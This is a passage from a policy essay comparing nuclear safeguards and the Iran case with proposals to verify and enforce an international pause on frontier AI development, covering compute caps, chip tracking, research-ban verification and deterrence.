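The payoffs are invented, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The dates are also very sensitive to the risks that governments perceive. Gan reruns the game with catastrophe risks from the model's own simulated race, which are much higher, at 80 percent. A leader facing that risk would rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart does not deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement is sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

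The agreement also fails if racing is much safer. If racing carries a 28 percent risk, the threat to restart is believable from the beginning, but governments have less to gain from cooperating. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement is sustainable only through month 0.1.

Overtaking a paused leader also may not be decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader stays paused for the full 36 months. The follower moves ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Cheating benefits the follower in that case only if it can do something important with its temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's computers.

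Finally, the model includes only two countries and assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. In Plan A, countries other than the United States and China would own 45 percent of the world's compute by 2040. Some of them could presumably run secret programs, so even if the United States and China trusted each other completely, they would still have to watch the others.

Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast, and a negotiator should not plan around it. The claim that the window shrinks is more credible because it depends on far fewer assumptions. If the frontier stands still while compute grows, and more compute speeds up research, a secret program that starts later will need less time to catch up.

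### Fissile material and AI latency

Nuclear latency can grow legally too, as Japan's would if the Rokkasho plant opened. But plutonium is a physical stock that inspectors can weigh, and a government can stop adding to it by ending reprocessing. The amount needed for a bomb also stays about the same from year to year. Governments that want to keep a country at a fixed distance from a weapon can therefore negotiate limits on its material and on the machines that produce more, as they did with Iran in 2015.

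A limit on training runs does not keep an AI program at a fixed distance from superintelligence. Every party can obey the limit while building data centres for its customers, and a government that decided to cheat could use those data centres for research. Their owners wouldn't have to hide or misreport anything beforehand. The nuclear equivalent would be power stations that made a country's centrifuges faster each year they stayed open.

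A permitted program would also accumulate knowledge. Under Plan A, companies may keep studying new training methods as long as they publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay sympathetic to the plan, points out that a cheater could start using all the banned methods almost immediately. Inspectors can count chips, as they can weigh fissile material, but they have no comparable measure for methods that are widely known but unused.

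Forethought is also more pessimistic than Gan about the effect of growing compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make a runaway burst of AI-driven research about five times as fast. Gan assumes that speed grows with the square root of compute, which would make it only about three times as fast. Forethought estimates that compute in Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, after which progress that would have taken a year could take a day.

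### Capping compute

The most direct remedy is to cap total compute as well as the size of training runs. Chips are the part of AI latency that most resembles fissile material. In Gan's model, a complete freeze would stop the response window from shrinking.

Plan A partly does this. It would limit compute growth through tradable caps, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. From 2034 compute would grow by roughly 60 percent a year, compared with fourfold annual growth in Gan's example. Gan doesn't test the slower rate, but by a rough calculation with the model's equations, it would lengthen the 18.9 months to 4 to 5.5 years, about as long as Plan A's pause.

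That is less reassuring if China is close behind in 2035, and Plan A would help China get close by making algorithms public and letting it nearly catch up in compute. In Gan's formula for equal rivals, with a 12-month lead counting as decisive, slower growth moves the last sustainable date from month 12.4 to about month 31, which is only halfway through the pause. Plan A would also freeze development later than Gan's example does, when AI is already much better at AI research and therefore more dangerous.

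The AI Futures Project knows about this problem, and its plan is for any country that cheats to lose its AI industry. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted permission from the other.

Forethought doubts that a government would go through with the destruction. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing with its data centres intact and retaliating, which would destroy both countries' data centres. Because each country may keep some chips in protected storage, retaliation would also reduce China's compute from about half of America's to about a tenth. Gan's game has much the same weakness, since a leader who fears the race too much won't restart it.

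Forethought would rather freeze hardware at the beginning and let software improve slowly, though it isn't sure this is the safer approach. A freeze avoids building up the chips that make a broken agreement so dangerous. Governments could still add chips later if software turned out to be the riskier path, which would be much easier than persuading companies to destroy chips they had already bought. But large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read, and software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

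### Restricting research or agreeing to a shorter pause

Governments could restrict research too, as the MIRI draft would, so that fewer dangerous methods are available to a cheater. They could also slow the spread of methods from the leader to the follower. Gan estimates that halving this spread would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. Both gains are useful but modest, and research is harder to inspect than a data centre.

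The remaining option is to accept that the agreement won't last and use the time it provides. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month mutual pause spent on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause to 7 percent. These results assume that the danger ends once the first country finishes, for example because that country can protect everyone else. If the second country continues anyway, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is still 79 percent.

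A short pause therefore needs a plan for what happens afterwards. The restart date should be early enough that no party would gain by cheating late in the pause, and the parties could extend the pause if monitoring became cheaper or compute grew more slowly than expected. Plan A's five years would be easier to defend as a series of renewals, each based on a new estimate of the response window, than as a single commitment made in 2029.

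## How breaches are detected

A pause in AI development can last only while each government trusts that it would discover a secret program in time to respond. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. They are good at noticing when known material goes missing but much worse at finding undeclared plants.

### Declaring and counting nuclear material

A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the NPT signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The state declares what material it has and where. It must also tell inspectors about a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. Inspectors then compare the building with the plans and choose where to measure the material passing through it.

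After that, the work resembles an audit. For each plant and accounting period, inspectors calculate:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and send samples to laboratories to check the operator's figures. Between visits, cameras record the storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

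At a plant that handles liquids and powders, the measured amount of nuclear material rarely matches the records exactly, because no measurement is perfect. A 1 percent error in measuring a year's planned output at Japan's Rokkasho plant would be 32 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four bombs by the IAEA's standard. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely on constant surveillance as well as the records.

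### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, rather than trace every gram. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for waste during manufacture. For plutonium the figure is 8 kilograms, which is not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms.

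Inspectors also have to notice the loss of nuclear material quickly. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes the state has already made and tested the bomb's other parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Standard goal for noticing a loss |
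|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the two most dangerous materials, the time allowed for detection is longer than the time needed to convert the material into bomb parts. A state that took plutonium metal could have the parts ready about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline for detecting the loss, so inspectors could meet their goal and still be too late. The risk of getting caught may discourage a government from trying, but the agency calls this effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

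### Iraq's secret program

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government began a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year, checked the reactor fuel Iraq had declared and found all of it present. Iraq was also doing weapons work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

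The agency had the legal power to request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to look for a secret plant, and nobody had told it where to look.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash program to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel that inspectors were checking. The inspectors visited about every six months, so Iraq might have had time to extract the uranium before anyone noticed. The Gulf War interrupted the work.

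The rest of Iraq's nuclear program came to light after its defeat in 1991. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and a defector told American officials about machines that enriched uranium with electromagnets, a 1940s method that Western experts had considered obsolete. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the machines away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Intelligence agencies had also missed most of the program. Coalition planners had only a couple of nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began, but inspectors later found more than 20.

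### The Additional Protocol

Before 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked whether states' nuclear declarations were correct. That year it began looking for ways to check whether they were also complete, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

A state that accepts the protocol reports its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and its fuel-cycle research, including research that uses no nuclear material. It also describes every building on its nuclear sites, which would have covered the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces for dust, which may contain particles of enriched uranium years after enrichment has stopped.

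The protocol also gives governments a reason to admit breaches. South Korea disclosed its enrichment experiments in 2004, while it was preparing its first declaration under the protocol.

Accepting the protocol is voluntary. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of them also had the protocol. Even with the protocol, inspectors often can't give full assurance. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. For another 61, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. A state can also stop cooperating, as Iran did most recently in November 2026 by refusing to discuss monitoring while under threat of attack (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026)).

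### What inspectors owe to spies

Inspectors have rarely found a secret plant by themselves. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and many people suspect that a foreign intelligence service had tipped off the group. The United States, Britain and France exposed a second Iranian plant, at Fordow, in 2009. American and British intelligence traced a shipload of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in 2003. In 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that the IAEA did not know about.

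The best counterexample is North Korea, where the International Atomic Energy Agency's own laboratory work in 1992 contradicted the government's account of its plutonium. But inspectors were already at the nuclear site because North Korea had declared it.

Intelligence agencies also make mistakes. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the US government said that Saddam Hussein had restarted his nuclear program. IAEA inspectors working in Iraq reported no evidence of this, and they were right. Inspectors can use intelligence to decide where to look, and then check whether it is accurate. This works only if governments share what they know, and they sometimes keep quiet about a friendly country's program.

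### Tracking chips from the factory

The MIRI draft treats AI chips much as the NPT treats nuclear material. Monitoring would begin when factories make the processors and memory, and continue until technicians install the finished chips in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, while uranium deposits are much more widespread. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

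Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Governments would have 120 days to find them and bring any large group of them under monitoring. The draft sets the threshold for monitoring at the computing power of 16 H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. Governments would update their registers of monitored chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

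The number 16 comes from the draft's limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. The 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a training run requires monitoring, and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

This is the draft's nearest equivalent to a significant quantity with a conversion time, but the time shrinks as the number of chips grows. At the same rate per chip, 1,600 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a week, and 100,000 could do it in under three hours. Inspectors who came every few months could not stop a large data centre from breaking the limit, so the draft requires continuous monitoring. But a run of 10^24 FLOP with today's methods would fall far short of superintelligence, so governments might still have time to respond after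 a breach. They would have less time after the loss of a significant quantity, which may be all that a state needs for a bomb.

Detecting a breach depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. The compute needed for a violation falls every year as training methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find in *How to Catch a GPU* that as this threshold falls, detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable before other parts of enforcement do.

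### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared data centre could legally run existing models for customers but not train large new ones. To tell which it was doing, inspectors might measure the building's power use, heat and network traffic, or install monitors on the chips. Operators would also declare what their chips had done, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to see whether the results matched.

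A simpler method is to limit how fast the chips can exchange data. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run one. Slow connections would therefore let a data centre run models for its customers but make large training runs impractical. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

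These methods are meant mainly to catch training, but a finished model can also do AI research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Claude's growing role in Anthropic's research suggests that this is no longer true. Inspectors would now need to know what a model was working on, as well as whether its chips were training a new one. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if governments let models improve for too long before signing an agreement.

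### Verifying a ban on research

Research is harder to inspect than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, including embedded auditors, interviews, sting operations and lie detectors. Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. Whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. For companies that inspectors already know about, the best methods would be automated reviews of their code and of what people ask their models to do.

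Scher also recommends checking permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods. A new method would suggest that someone had done banned research, and the check would stop the developer from using it on a large, monitored cluster.

The group of people to watch is fairly small. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. Under their draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the researcher's own government could supervise. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and nondisclosure agreements would not bind them. Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

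Most researchers would probably stop once the work became illegal. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Whistleblowing depends on a secret project employing people who might report it. For now, such a project would need human experts as well as chips. Scher expects that once AI can do the research by itself, a project will need only the chips, so there may be hardly anyone left to report it. Inspectors could at least monitor the AI systems doing the research more closely than they could monitor human researchers, since that raises fewer legal and moral objections.

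Scher, who works at MIRI, is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. This doubt is worth taking seriously because MIRI wants such a ban.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 a year. But the governing council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China, its first members, could each block inspections on their own territory. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can't refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever asked for one. In practice, the United States and China would probably depend on their own spies to check each other, much as they do with nuclear weapons.

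### Secrets in data centres

A government can usually show inspectors its reactors without giving away much else, but inspecting a data centre could expose military intelligence, customers' files and the weights of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. China could hardly be sure that the United States wasn't training a forbidden model at a National Security Agency data centre without checking what the computers there were doing. It's hard to imagine the agency letting Chinese inspectors in, or China letting Americans into its own equivalent.

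The IAEA has dealt with a milder version of this problem. In 2004 Brazil kept its centrifuges at Resende behind panels, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of argument, inspectors agreed to see only the surrounding pipes and check the uranium that went in and came out. This worked because uranium doesn't vanish inside a centrifuge, so inspectors can compare the amounts without seeing the machine. They can't check computation the same way, because a data centre's electricity bill shows roughly how hard its chips worked but not whether the work was legal.

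One technical reply is to use an automated reviewer, which could read a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it broke the rules. Scher points out that inspectors would still need proof that the reviewer had seen everything and that nobody could trick it. If this worked, it might also be cheaper than human inspection, and in Gan's model cheaper monitoring lets a pause last longer.

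Another reply is to build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips. These monitors could report the type of work a chip is doing without revealing its content. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat in secret. By late 2025, the researchers had seen little progress.

These replies are fairly persuasive for commercial data centres. Companies would object, but many already keep their secrets on cloud providers' computers, and inspectors could start with slower connections while engineers worked on something better.

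The replies are weaker for military and intelligence sites. Under the draft, these sites could have more automated checks and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might find this unfair. This arrangement would also give inspectors the least access at the sites a rival is most likely to worry about.

The NPT is little help in designing inspections for a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would need its most thorough inspections in the United States and China, but the NPT doesn't require them or the other nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. These states choose which civilian plants to open to the IAEA, and their weapons sites stay closed.

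American and Soviet arms control is a better precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors from each side could wait outside a former missile factory in the other's country, and weigh and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that came out. They didn't need to go inside, because a missile is too big to carry out unnoticed. But a trained model can fit on a few hard drives, so inspectors checking vehicles at the exit could miss it. Until both militaries trust some automated monitor, the draft's only fallback for a site that inspectors can't verify is to switch off its AI chips, and neither government is likely to do that at its own intelligence agencies.

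## Iran: punishing a member close to the threshold

Inspectors can report a breach, but governments decide how to respond. With Iran, they have tried negotiation, sanctions, a detailed agreement, sabotage and two bombing campaigns since 2002, even though, as far as outsiders know, Iran has never had a nuclear weapon.

### Exposure and the first sanctions

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need. Britain, France and Germany opened talks with Iran, which agreed in late 2003 to suspend enrichment and give inspectors the wider access of the Additional Protocol. Iran's AMAD weapons work stopped around the same time.

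The suspension broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed making the uranium gas that centrifuges enrich. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching, and when Iran refused, it passed four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010. These banned nuclear and missile trade, froze assets and eventually stopped most sales of heavy weapons to Iran.

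Iran kept adding centrifuges anyway. In 2010 it began enriching uranium to 20 percent, officially for a research reactor. Reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work of making bomb-grade uranium.

The sanctions that hurt most came from outside the UN. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports had roughly halved by 2013, the year serious negotiations began.

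### The 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Its main limits were these:

- Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power reactors, until 2031.
- It would hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium until 2031, down from about 10 tons.
- It would run 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz for ten years, having installed about 19,000 across its plants.
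- It would stop enriching for 15 years at Fordow, its plant inside a mountain.
- It would redesign the Arak reactor to make far less plutonium.
- It would apply the Additional Protocol and accept extra monitoring of its centrifuge factories and uranium mines.

In return, the other governments lifted most nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016.

American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon. That year would give other governments time to notice and respond, like the response window in Gan's model of an AI pause. The limits on centrifuges and on the uranium stockpile reinforced each other, because fewer centrifuges enrich uranium more slowly and a smaller, less enriched stockpile leaves more enrichment to do.

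Critics objected that the most important limits would expire. After 2031 Iran could have built an enrichment industry of any size under ordinary safeguards, cutting its breakout time to weeks. Supporters replied that the limits would last 15 years, longer than any bombing campaign was likely to set the program back.

### American withdrawal and enrichment to 60 percent

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. He restored American sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran.

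Iran stayed within the limits for another year while the European governments tried to keep trade going. They set up a special payment company, but it completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods. From mid-2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. In December 2020, days after assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led AMAD, Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In April, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching to 60 percent.

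Uranium at 60 percent has two other atoms for every three atoms of uranium-235, so very little work remains. Iran had no convincing civilian use for it. The change in breakout time was dramatic, by the estimates of US officials and intelligence agencies:

| Date | Iran's position | Time to make bomb-grade uranium for one weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2007 | First centrifuges running at Natanz | Probably 3–8 years |
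| Early 2015 | About 19,000 centrifuges installed | 2–3 months |
| 2016–2018 | Within the deal's limits | At least 12 months |
| Early 2021 | Limits exceeded, 20 percent enrichment under way | 3–4 months |
| Early 2023 | Nearly 90 kg at 60 percent | About 12 days |
| May 2025 | More than 400 kg at 60 percent | Probably less than a week |
| Late 2026 | Stock unverified, known plants destroyed or badly damaged | No reliable public estimate |

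These figures cover only the uranium. Weaponization would add time, and estimates for that run from a few months to more than a year.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. That day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American bombers joined on 22 June. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

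Israel's government said Iran had secretly begun work on weaponization. But US intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said during the war that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. If the intelligence agencies were right, Israel and the United States attacked Iran for how close it had come to a bomb, before it had decided to build one.

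UN sanctions returned three months later through a procedure called snapback. Ordinarily, any permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Under the 2015 deal, a party could complain that Iran was violating it, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China couldn't block the sanctions' return.

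Britain, France and Germany used the procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refuse to recognise them. The United States had tried to use the procedure in 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members objected that it had already left the deal.

### The war of 2026 and what inspectors can still see

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. They struck command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields. They also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

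In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on principles for ending the war (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). The two sides soon disagreed about what it meant for inspections. Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites under the interim deal, but Tehran insisted they could visit only after a final deal (Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026)).

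By November they still hadn't visited. The newest IAEA report, sent to member states on 13 November, puts Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Grossi has said this is enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran enriched it further. At 60 percent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the agency counts 25 kilograms as roughly one bomb's worth.

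But the 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. The agency can't establish how much uranium is left, what form it is in or where Iran keeps it, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but by the November report they hadn't verified it for 17 months.

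They know even less about the new plant at Isfahan. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that the 2025 strikes targeted, but the agency doesn't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. This matters because uranium enriched to 60 percent needs little further enrichment to reach bomb grade. By a rough calculation, a connected group, or cascade, of about 170 of Iran's advanced centrifuges could turn it into enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon in about a month. A cascade that size would fit in an ordinary industrial building.

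Inspectors can still see the Bushehr power station, which they visited in September 2026. It runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent, and few people worry about it. Iran told the agency that talks on wider monitoring couldn't proceed under American threats to attack again. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed that the agency must keep its findings confidential. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

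Before the 2025 strikes, inspectors knew how much near-bomb-grade uranium Iran had and could check it. The bombing removed most of Iran's known ability to enrich uranium, but the outside world lost most of its knowledge of the program. Whether the strikes were worth that loss depends on whether Iran can recover the uranium and has working centrifuges somewhere, and inspectors can no longer find out either.

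### The bills to leave the NPT

The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice, and Iranian politicians have debated doing so since the summer of 2026. In August Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, complained that membership "does nothing to prevent a U.S. attack", a remark translated in AGSI's *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*. The next day, a hard-line member of parliament told a newspaper that a withdrawal bill was under consideration.

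On 20 September, another member of parliament used its most urgent procedure to submit a proposal to leave the treaty, according to Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026). He argued that staying in brought Iran nothing but harm. But Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, said that higher officials had given instructions not to leave. He thought Iran should leave once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal in parliament could do harm.

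A deputy speaker of Iran's parliament said in late September that members would consider a proposal to withdraw from the NPT, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). In November another senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

Most recently, on 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, said the bills were ready and parliament would pass one urgently, but only after a decision by Iran's top leadership (NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026)). The foreign ministry's spokesman said the treaty still applied to Iran as long as it was a member. Because of the notice period, Iran will remain bound through December 2026 even if its leaders decide to withdraw.

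The threat could be just a bargaining tactic, but Ali Alfoneh, who compiled the AGSI review, suspects it is more, because a new book by the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian describes senior leaders considering withdrawal for years. One idea in 2019 was to respond to the American exit from the deal by suspending Iran's NPT commitments and negotiating directly with Trump.

Ardestani's advice probably explains why Iran hasn't left the treaty. Announcing its withdrawal would give its enemies a reason to attack during the three months when it had neither the treaty's protection nor a bomb. Staying in while keeping inspectors out is less risky for Iran, but it is bad for the norm, because other governments can no longer treat Iran's membership as evidence of what Iran is doing.

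### The Review Conference of May 2026

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they try to adopt a final document by consensus. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without one, after four weeks of talks. It was the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022.

The 2026 NPT Review Conference failed to agree on a text, in large part because of the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, based on diplomats' accounts, that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded plants. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, never put the text to a decision because he saw no consensus.

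The sentence sounds like a restatement of Article II, which Iran accepted more than 50 years ago. It caused offence partly because it singled out one country. "Never" also goes further than the treaty, which allows members to leave. Iran would have been making a permanent promise while the states that had bombed it escaped criticism.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that earlier drafts said much more about Iran, including its undeclared material and the findings against it. After the conference collapsed, the American representative accused Iran of holding the other members "hostage" and said that the review process might have lost its relevance.

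The document had other problems besides Iran. Viet had dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, blames the five nuclear-weapon states for stripping out firm commitments to disarm. Many other members were unhappy with what remained, and might have stayed unhappy even if everyone had adopted the document.

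The failure has no legal effect. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded reporters that every obligation in the treaty still applies, and the NPT has survived failed conferences before. More worryingly, members couldn't agree to criticise either a state that broke its safeguards agreement or the states that bombed plants under safeguards. They will not hold another review conference until 2031.

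### Whether the pressure worked

Supporters of pressure can point out that Iran had an organised weapons effort in 2003 and still had no bomb 23 years later, despite having enough material for several. In 2007 US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped its weapons work primarily in response to international pressure. Serious negotiations began shortly after oil sanctions were imposed, and Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium to get the sanctions lifted.

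This argument treats very different policies as one. From 2015 onwards, breakout time was longest when Iran was getting something in return for restraint, and shortest after the United States withdrew the reward and restored sanctions. Defenders of Trump's policy reply that Iran took its biggest steps after he lost the 2020 election, when it expected less pressure. But those steps also followed the killing of Fakhrizadeh and the explosion at Natanz, so the timing fits either explanation.

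The opposing argument is that other governments have learned to get a bomb quickly, before anyone can stop them. Rezaei argued this in August, saying that Trump's attack had increased the desire for nuclear weapons around the world. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and his claim that Iran fully complied with its safeguards is false, since the IAEA's board has twice found that it did not. Other governments could just as well learn from Iran's case not to hide an enrichment plant.

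The lesson is also hard to act on. A country without enrichment or reprocessing plants would need years to build them, and after Iran it has more reason to fear an attack while it does. The lesson is most useful to states that already have latency. Some of those, like Japan, have a nuclear-armed protector, so they need a bomb less but are also less likely to be attacked if they build one.

Earlier air strikes are mixed evidence on whether bombing stops a nuclear program. Iraq began a much larger secret effort after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, though it was soon in a civil war.

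Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the argument:

- **Iranian records.** If leaders decided to build a bomb and backed down for fear of punishment, pressure deserves much of the credit. If they only ever wanted the option, it deserves less.
- **Other states' plants.** If the pessimists are right, more governments will refuse the Additional Protocol, put new plants underground and keep larger stocks close to bomb grade. If pressure is a good teacher, governments will accept tighter inspection or give up plans to enrich. Saudi Arabia is the one to watch, because it has promised to match Iran.
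- **The missing uranium.** If inspectors return and find the stock untouched, that would suggest that Iran's leaders are still holding back even after two wars. If Iran has secretly enriched it further, records of when it decided to do so would matter a great deal, since a decision made after June 2025 would suggest that the strikes caused what they were meant to prevent.

The evidence so far suggests that pressure worked best when Iran could end it by accepting limits on its nuclear program. There is much less evidence that pressure works without that option, and it is too early to judge whether the bombing worked.

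### Punishing approach as heavily as success

A threat deters someone from taking a further step only if taking it would leave them worse off. Economists call this marginal deterrence. For example, if robbery carries the same sentence as murder, a robber has less reason to spare the witness.

Suppose a threshold state expects a 40 percent chance of attack if it stays at the threshold and a 50 percent chance if it builds a bomb. Building adds only 10 percentage points to the risk, which may not be enough to deter the state if having a bomb would protect it afterwards. If the risk of staying at the threshold fell to 5 percent, the same 50 percent risk for building would deter the state much more strongly.

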